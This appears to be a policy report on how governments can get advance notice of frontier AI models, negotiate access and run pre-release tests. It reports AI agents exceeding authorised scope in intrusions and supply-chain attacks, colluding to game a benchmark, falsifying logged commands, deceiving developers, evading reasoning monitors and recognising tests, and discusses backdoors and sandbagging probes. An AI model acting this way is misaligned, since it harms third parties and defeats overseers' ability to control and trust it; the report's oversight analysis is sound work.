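Suppose the cluster sustains 2 × 10^19 operations a second, which is roughly what 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Training then takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. The run passes 10^25 operations on day 6 and 10^26 on day 58. Assume also that staff start using the model internally on day 110 and that the company releases it to everyone on day 200.

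| Rule | Trigger | Date in the example | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planned training above 10^26 operations | Before day 1, by up to six months under the proposed rule | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Knowledge that training will pass 10^25 | Day 14 at the latest | AI Office |
| SB 53, summaries on internal use | A risk assessment of internal use | Between day 110 and about day 200 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
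| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | The developer's own choice | At any time; up to 30 days' access from day 170 | US agencies |
| China's filing, if the service opens there | Public launch | Before day 200 | Cyberspace Administration |
| SB 53 and RAISE, transparency reports | Deployment | Day 200 | The public |
| EU code of practice, Model Report | Placing on the market | Day 200, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office |

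The date for Article 52 assumes that the developer made its estimate just before the run. If it settled the plan a month earlier, the notice was due two weeks before training began. The run crosses the European threshold on day 6, but that date would matter only if the developer had not foreseen the crossing, in which case the notice would be due by day 20.

Day 58, when the run passes 10^26 operations halfway through training, matters even less. SB 53 already treats a company as a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold, and passing it doesn't oblige the company to tell anyone about the model.

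The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. Here the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26, which is far above the European threshold of 10^25. With the same margin, a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be just over the threshold, so it would be prudent to notify anyway.

European officials would hear of this model about six months before its release, while California officials might not hear of it until release day. If the developer sent its last quarterly summary on day 109, just before staff began using the model, the next would be due around day 200.

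### Why computing power is a poor trigger on its own

Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can calculate it in advance and an auditor can check it against the chips and the electricity bill. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. But the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is becoming a worse one because developers now get much of the improvement after the large training run. They train the finished model further on hard problems with checkable answers. They also let it work longer on each task or connect it to better tools, neither of which involves training.

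Article 52 handles such improvements badly. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever the developer does to it after the large training run, so the company in the example notifies once, around day 1. If by day 300 it has made the same base model much better at breaking into computers, Article 52 doesn't seem to require a second notice, and the first could cover several products with different names. The Model Report should record the change, if the company has signed the code. SB 53 is stricter on paper, since a "substantially modified version" needs its own report, but much depends on what the developer considers substantial.

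Small models trained on the output of large ones can also fall outside the rule. Suppose the developer uses about 2 × 10^24 operations to generate 1 trillion tokens of training text with its new model. It then uses another 3 × 10^24 to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this text. Under the guidelines, the developer counts both amounts but not the 1.8 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model. The total of 5 × 10^24 is half the threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the large model's ability. The Commission might answer that the small model is a later stage of the large one. Its guidelines mention this technique, called distillation, as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

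A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model in the example, that threshold is 6 × 10^25 operations. A specialist firm could use a hundredth of that to make the model far more dangerous in one field, and it would not have to give notice.

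The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. A company may argue in its notification that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission judges this against a standard that rises as the technology improves. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. That seems right, because officials want to know about the capability whether or not the company has a plan to contain it.

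A capability trigger would deal with most of these cases, but it takes more work to set up. The developer needs a test it can run itself, so a classified benchmark like the one under the US order of June 2026 would not work. It also needs a set score at which it must give notice. The developer has to make a serious attempt to find out what the model can do, with refusals switched off, suitable tools and enough tries. A company that would rather not give notice has an incentive to test half-heartedly, because that produces a low score.

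The developer also has to test on a schedule. It could test each time the computing power used has doubled, at the end of the run, and after every major round of later training. For the run above, starting from 10^25 operations, the doubling tests would fall on days 12, 24, 47 and 93. Because a model can improve a lot between two tests, the score that triggers notice should be well below the one that worries officials.

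Even a good capability trigger can't take effect until there is something to test. An arrangement meant to give early warning should therefore base the first notice on computing power, when the developer commits to the training run, and a second on test scores. It also needs a third trigger, the start of internal deployment, because some models are never released.

Several people now want more disclosure at that stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Nobody could enforce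 this waiting period without knowing when it began, so such a law would also need a notice rule for internal models.

### What the notice should contain

Article 52 requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The guidelines interpret this as the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company calculated it. The developer in the example could send "1.8 × 10^26" with a paragraph of explanation. The AI Office would then know that a large model was coming, but not what it was for or when it would arrive.

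A company that wants to avoid the classification has to provide much more information. The Commission expects the company to include actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises it to add the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. The AI Office may therefore learn more about models whose makers consider them harmless than about models that everyone agrees are powerful.

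Officials who negotiate their own agreement can do better. To plan a test they need roughly the following:

- a code name for the model, and the earlier model it builds on, if any;
- the planned computing power, with start and end dates for training;
- the capabilities the developer expects, and the forecasts or early scores behind that view;
- the date on which staff or the company's own agents will start to use it, and for what;
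- the planned dates for trusted partners and for general release;
- two people whom officials can reach at any hour.

The developer should mark each entry as measured, estimated or undecided. Most entries will be guesses at the start of a training run, and a company will be more willing to give its honest guess if nobody can later treat it as a promise. The company will also want to know who else may read the file, since the list would be valuable to a competitor. How to protect the information companies file is therefore part of the same negotiation.

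### Who receives it

In the EU, companies must submit notifications, Model Reports and serious incident reports to the AI Office through a platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the platform as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. In the United States, a developer might have to deal with CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and a White House task force, and no published rule identifies which of them to notify first.

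OpenAI's dealings with Australia in 2026 show what can happen when nobody has settled beforehand when to give notice, to whom and what to say. OpenAI sent notice of an incident after it had happened, not advance notice of a model, but the handling went wrong in ways that would undermine advance notice too.

OpenAI discovered the June intrusion into Medicare's statistics service in mid-August, during a review of old training runs prompted by its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The first notices came nearly four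 weeks after the discovery and the last almost six.

OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph e-mail at a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia. The e-mail began with notice of a security vulnerability that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its models' activity, which a busy reader could have taken for a routine bug report. Nine days earlier, on 1 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person, and the subject hadn't come up.

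At the parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his other explanation, that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. Both instincts are common among engineers, and the same people would bring them to a notice about a new model, where the facts are even less certain.

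Kwon also agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. The agency had no other way of knowing, and governments likewise depend on developers to tell them about unreleased models.

IT-Online's summary of OpenAI's statement describes the model as experimental, internal-only and not intended for public release. Officials could have learned from a notice of internal deployment that such a model existed and was running without the full set of public safeguards. They wouldn't have learned that it was about to enter a Medicare server, which OpenAI didn't know either.

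The incident-reporting laws passed so far might not have applied. RAISE will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, but SB 53's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. It probably excludes an intrusion that exposed aggregate statistics. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them. The company reported a later case to New South Wales faster, within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to live monitoring of its training runs.

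A government can prevent much of this before any developer has something to report. It can publish one address for AI notices, have someone monitor it day and night, and name a second contact in case the first doesn't answer. Under the agreement, the time allowed for giving notice should run from discovery, or from the decision to train, even if the developer hasn't finished its own analysis. The agreement should also count notice as given only when an official has acknowledged it, so that the developer remains responsible for following up on an unread e-mail.

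### When plans change

In the same essay of 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the large first phase of training) for a new model by at least six weeks and might wait longer. Anyone who had booked testers around the old date would have had to rebook them. Companies choose whether to publish such essays, so officials cannot rely on them to learn of schedule changes.

European law covers a few kinds of change. A developer that started below the threshold must notify the Commission once it expects to cross it. A developer that persuaded the Commission its model posed no systemic risk must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Signatories of the code send a revised Model Report within five business days of completing it, and they revise the report at least every six months for their most capable models. But a company that has notified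 under Article 52 doesn't appear to have any duty to report that it later doubled, postponed or cancelled the training run.

An agreement can fill that gap with a few fixed triggers. For computing power, the Commission's 30 per cent margin would work: the developer would send a correction if its new estimate differed from the old one by more than that. The developer should also report the start of internal use, the cancellation of a run, and a two-week shift in any planned date, which is enough to disrupt a test schedule. Officials should ask for a short confirmation every month even when nothing has changed, because otherwise they can't tell whether a developer is keeping to its plan or has forgotten to send an update.

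## Deciding how deep the access should go

Once officials know that a model is coming, they have to agree with the developer on what they may do with it. Their access can range from sending the model questions, as any customer can, to holding a copy of its weights. Each deeper level of access lets them answer questions they couldn't answer before, but it also requires more from both sides and exposes more secrets to more people.

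*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. Black-box access lets testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further, and white-box access gives them full access to the model's internals. The paper then defines three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining the kind of access with the information testers receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rate how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusions about a company.

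The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and neither scale is precise enough for a contract. AL1 alone covers asking the model ordinary questions, testing versions with reduced safeguards, and reading the model's written reasoning. Officials learn quite different things from each, so an agreement should list each permission separately.

### Questions through the public interface

Officials can use a model as customers do to find out whether it gives dangerous help and how hard a user has to push to get it. This costs little and exposes no secrets. But when a model refuses a request, testers may not learn whether it could have fulfilled it, and caps on requests can keep them from collecting enough answers.

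Skilled testers can still find serious faults from outside. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says the early access helped the team understand how the system was built, but it is unclear how much CAISI would have missed without it.

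Query-only tests are much weaker evidence when they find nothing. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, and his co-authors criticised such audits in 2024. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat the main reasons: testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, the results depend on how they prompt the model, and the method has proved unreliable at finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, possible sequences. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 10 billion years.

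### A reduced-safeguard version

With a reduced-safeguard version, officials can estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. To provide one, the developer can either switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that was not trained to refuse. If the developer only switches off the classifiers, the model may still refuse some tasks, and its test scores will then understate its abilities. The agreement should specify which version officials will get.

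UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulated security exercise with a defined scope. Astra went outside that scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that other people build on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

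These figures compare models rather than depths of access, so they don't show how many attacks a shallower test would have caught. But OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so a test of the public version might well have found nothing.

OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This result and AISI's may both be correct, because the tests differ. But officials who had relied on the company's tests would have expected less of the behaviour that AISI found to be more frequent. Officials need their own tests as well as a suitable version of the model.

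Testing a reduced-safeguard version doesn't show officials what the public will be able to do with the released product, and the test conditions are still artificial. AISI's main caveat about the Astra test was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. In December 2026 the institute reported that, with their safeguards disabled, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. An alert team at a real company might have stopped the models.

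Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In another evaluation, UK AISI disabled Sol's cyber classifiers and gave its agents live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reported in August that the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

Developers have also given the two institutes information about their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic provided several versions of their classifiers, along with documented weaknesses and the scores the classifiers assigned. Testers with this information can target known weaknesses instead of guessing where they are. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports. These are companies' own accounts of partnerships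 they were pleased with, so they are better evidence that deeper access is practicable than of how much it adds.

### Reasoning traces and full logs

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself while it works on a task. A full log also records the commands it ran, the replies it received and the files it changed. Officials can collect both in their own tests if the developer lets them see the raw reasoning, but they need the developer's logs to see what the model did elsewhere.

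The Astra test shows why a model's reasoning matters. According to Help Net Security, Astra frequently sought approval for an attack, and a canned response left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning showed it suspected that no human had written the response. Officials who saw only its actions could have mistaken this for a simple misunderstanding.

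METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, had much more access to logs when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days working at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

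The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

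The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's records might have concluded that the agents were stealing the answers. Locking the answers away is the natural response to theft, but a company that knows the real motive will also look at the impossible tasks.

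The choice of logs also affected what the investigators learned. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. On their third visit the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent that organised much of the work. Officials should therefore have a say in how a developer selects the logs, or at least know which search it ran.

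METR had logs and could ask for more data, but it couldn't search OpenAI's systems or query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the safeguards had worked. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

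Even complete logs are difficult to use. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that the team didn't catch for some time. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false entries, because the agents that produced them had learned to run a different command from the one recorded. METR found only small tests of this trick but couldn't rule out subtler uses. Officials should ask for network records from machines those agents couldn't reach and compare them with the transcripts.

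Reasoning traces may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade monitoring and concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend solely on its chain of thought, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's later finding that Astra's successor was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. The successor also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

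### Permission to fine-tune

Fine-tuning a model means training it a little further on chosen examples. Officials who are allowed to fine-tune a model can estimate what a thief could turn it into with a copy of the weights. They can also bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, which is why Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

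Suppose a model does badly on a set of hacking problems. Officials train it on a few hundred solved problems of the same kind and then test it on new ones. If the score jumps, the model may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it from the examples. Officials can check by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much, both models probably learned the skill from the examples.

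A fine-tuned model is a different model, so its behavior is weak evidence of how the original will behave after release. The developer also has to host the altered copy and keep it away from ordinary users. The training examples are hazardous too, because anyone who obtained them could use them to remove the safeguards from a similar model. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2, the level that includes fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

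### Inspection of activations

While a model processes text, it computes lists of intermediate numbers called activations and a probability for every token it could write next. Officials who can see these numbers don't have to wait for rare behaviour to appear.

If a model gives each token in a ten-token harmful answer a probability of 0.4, it will write exactly that answer with a probability of 0.4^10, or about once in 9,500 tries. A tester who only reads answers would need nearly 29,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate the answer's probability from a single pass, but only for wordings they have thought of.

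Researchers with access to a model's activations can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that accompany dishonest statements. Probes may help to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, or that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested, even when its answers and written reasoning are both misleading. But a probe may have learned to recognise a topic rather than dishonesty, so officials should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

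The clearest evidence that deeper access changes what testers find comes from experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testers who manipulated the models' internals found harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts had missed. Charnock and colleagues cite these experiments but note that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. It is unclear how well the methods would work on the largest commercial systems in the few weeks before a release.

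Developers mainly worry that testers could reconstruct parts of the model. Token probabilities alone can reveal details of its architecture, and activations reveal more. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting officials run their analyses through a restricted interface. Officials then need an assurance that the company isn't watching what they look for.

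### Work inside the developer's own environment

So far the developer has chosen which model to show. Officials who work on its systems can look for what it hasn't shown, such as internal models, past incidents and the records behind a release decision. They can also question the engineers.

Brundage and colleagues define assurance levels that differ in how much access auditors get. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and mostly take the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's own tests, read its decision records and interview staff. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting this way, but they would probably miss a hidden training run or a determined effort to conceal something.

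AAL-3 requires years of continuous access to every model, along with detailed logs and computing records. AAL-4 would have to withstand deliberate deception, as arms-control verification does. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

Its cost estimates, which it calls highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. At those prices, CAISI's $10 million annual allocation would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits. Government staff may cost less than an audit firm, but officials will still have to reserve deep access for a few models.

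### Custody of the weights

With a copy of the weights on government computers, officials could run as many tests as they liked, retrain the model, and ask it classified questions without the developer seeing them. They could repeat a test years later, even after the company had withdrawn the model, and the company couldn't change the model between tests.

But the weights contain no logs, no record of internal deployment and none of the separate filters that protect the public product, so a government that held the weights would still need several of the shallower permissions. It would also need engineers who could run the model as well as its developer does, and enough hardware to hold it. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so officials would need at least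 two such servers. Each extra copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, which nobody could then recall.

Governments may eventually be able to get the main benefit without being given the weights. In a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, the model and the tests can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, it is more practical for the developer to host the model in an isolated environment and move it to a classified government facility only when the questions themselves are secret.

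### What developers have offered

The developers' public offers and promises, from shallow to deep, are:

- **Models and safeguards:** CAISI got "early access to ChatGPT Agent", in OpenAI's words, and both government institutes have tested versions with reduced safeguards.
- **Logs on request:** OpenAI gave METR transcripts that it attested were unredacted.
- **Selected internal systems:** in November 2026 OpenAI promised four outside organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.
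- **Access like an employee's:** Anthropic offered this in September 2026 to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

None of these offers mentions custody of the weights. The two deepest are for private organisations rather than government staff. OpenAI's is for four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. METR will look at monitoring and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

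Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to "selected" models, and each evaluator gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its task requires. An employee who finds something surprising can usually investigate it without renegotiating access. The agreements still provide the deepest access that OpenAI has announced, and they cover models in training and in internal use, which a test shortly before release would miss.

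Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Faculty's access would include watching training, talking to staff and examining how Anthropic builds and deploys models, but the standards for it weren't settled when Anthropic announced the arrangement.

A government learns from embedded evaluators only what they publish or are allowed to share. Officials who intend to rely on them should ask for the full report and have the right to receive it written into the evaluator's contract. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that regulators receive unredacted reports in some cases.

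### Inspectors who stay on site

In the nuclear industry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own resident inspectors at operating power plants. Its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector is coming. This access resembles what Anthropic has offered, except that the inspectors have a legal right to it and work for the government.

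The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The examiners see internal reports and talk to managers all year, so they can notice a change much sooner than if they inspected once a year. No government appears to have an equivalent team inside an AI developer.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors there. Ten years later JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades that had grown while federal examiners were working at the bank.

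Inspectors may also grow close to the people they inspect. They share a building, depend on the staff for explanations and may want a job there one day. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. The nuclear regulator tries to limit the problem by moving resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

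AI evaluators already feel a similar pressure. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies. Its team worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders in, and this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though METR stands by its conclusions. Accenture has more at stake commercially, because Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

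Government inspectors wouldn't depend on a developer's fees, but many would come from the same small group of specialists that developers recruit from. A government could rotate them every year or two, temporarily bar them from joining companies they had inspected, and have their evidence reviewed by a second team that never works on site. Companies may resist rotation for fear that an inspector will carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would stop embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once.

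### Matching the access to the question

Officials should decide what they need to know before they ask for access, and then ask for the least access that will tell them. They will get it sooner and have fewer secrets to protect. If they begin by demanding full access, they may spend the weeks before a launch negotiating over the model's internal activations when a version with reduced safeguards would have been enough.

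The agreement should also specify when officials may get deeper access. Reasonable triggers are a serious incident, a test result that contradicts the developer's own, or signs that the model recognised it was being tested. OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of their investigation on 29 July, 16 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. If the terms were settled in advance, officials could ask for the logs on the first day.

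Deeper access won't remove every doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested. The last column of the table therefore lists what officials still won't know.

| What officials want to know | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
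|---|---|---|
| Does the product give ordinary users dangerous help? | Questions through the public interface | Whether a more skilled user could get further |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A reduced-safeguard version | Abilities the testers failed to bring out |
| Why did it take a certain action in a government test? | Raw reasoning traces from that test | Whether the written reasoning is honest |
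| What has it done on the developer's machines? | The developer's full logs | Activity the logs missed or agents falsified |
| What could a thief turn it into? | Permission to fine-tune a reduced-safeguard version | What a thief with more time and data could add |
| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning, then activations if the result is unclear | Whether the probes measure the right thing |
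| Is the released model the one officials tested? | Continued access to the tested checkpoint, for comparison | Small changes that the comparison misses |
| Did the developer follow its own release rules? | Internal records and interviews with staff | Deliberate concealment |
| Is there an undisclosed training run? | Continuous access to computing records across the company | Computing capacity hidden elsewhere |
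| How does it answer questions the developer may not see? | A secure enclave once the method works at scale; until then, weights in a government facility | Whether it behaves the same in the developer's own product |

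## Running the tests within the review window

Once officials and a developer have agreed on access, officials have limited time to test the model, at most 30 days under the US order of June 2026. They can't also design the tests in that time. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated company network used for its December results on OpenAI's Astra models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

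Running the test was quick and cheap by comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that rate, officials could complete 100 runs, 25 at a time, in two and a half days for about $17,000. A testing body therefore needs finished tests, trained staff and results from older models before a new model arrives.

### From delivery to report

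Testers first confirm what they have received. The developer should give every version an identifier and state in writing which checkpoint it comes from and which safeguards are on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of one checkpoint for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One lacked the separate biological classifiers, a "railfree" one also lacked the model's own biological safeguards, and others had the full protection of the public product. By comparing them, SecureBio could tell which layer had stopped a request. Testers can also send the same short set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the review to check that nobody has changed the model.

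Next they set up the environment, meaning the tools, computers and simulated networks the model will work with. They should run an older model in it first. If that model does much worse than it used to, the fault is probably in the set-up.

Some test runs will break. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on Zero Energy before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. If the testers discard the broken run, they have 11 successes in 11 and can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is above 76 per cent. If they count it as a failure, that figure drops to 66 per cent. They should decide how to count broken runs before they see any results.

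Screening tests come next. These are short tasks that a program can score, and officials use the results to decide where to spend the rest of the window. In cybersecurity they are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system to find a hidden string. For chemistry, the American centre has DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a data company, developed it in partnership with the centre and has tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

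A screening test no longer helps compare the best models once they all score close to the maximum. UK AISI has six cyber tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small token budget. For a model like that, testers should go straight to the long tasks, which can take a day per run and produce far more material to read.

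Meanwhile, experts probe the model by hand, as SecureBio's virologists did. The organisation's tests show why someone has to read the answers as well as count them. One test measured whether a model would help a user get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping, which a count of refusals would have missed. SecureBio concluded that the substitution could reduce the direct risk, but that the same help might also work for a dangerous sequence.

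Testers should share draft findings as soon as they have something serious. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and four days later sent preliminary findings that the version without classifiers refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in the DNA-screening test. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request. If SecureBio had saved this finding for its final report on 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days to fix the problem before the public release.

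The developer should be free to correct factual errors and suggest ways to get the best performance out of the model, as OpenAI did. SecureBio kept control of its methods, and government testers should do the same.

A retest needs some new questions as well as the old ones, because a developer can fix the examples it was shown and leave the underlying weakness in place. Testers should also repeat a few capability tests, since training a model to refuse more may change other behaviour. The final report can give the model version, safeguards, tools, token budget and number of runs, including broken ones, and list what the testers did not have time to test.

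### What ten runs can show

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

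With only ten attempts, the usual exact method gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the model's true success rate on this network. A model at the lower end would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. The result rules out a model that can't do the task at all, but it fits both one that succeeds once in 14 tries and one that usually succeeds.

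Counting the steps completed gives officials more information from the same runs than recording only whether each run finished. A finish-only record wouldn't distinguish a model that got halfway from one that failed at the first step. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for this result is 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps considerably with the earlier checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 37 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

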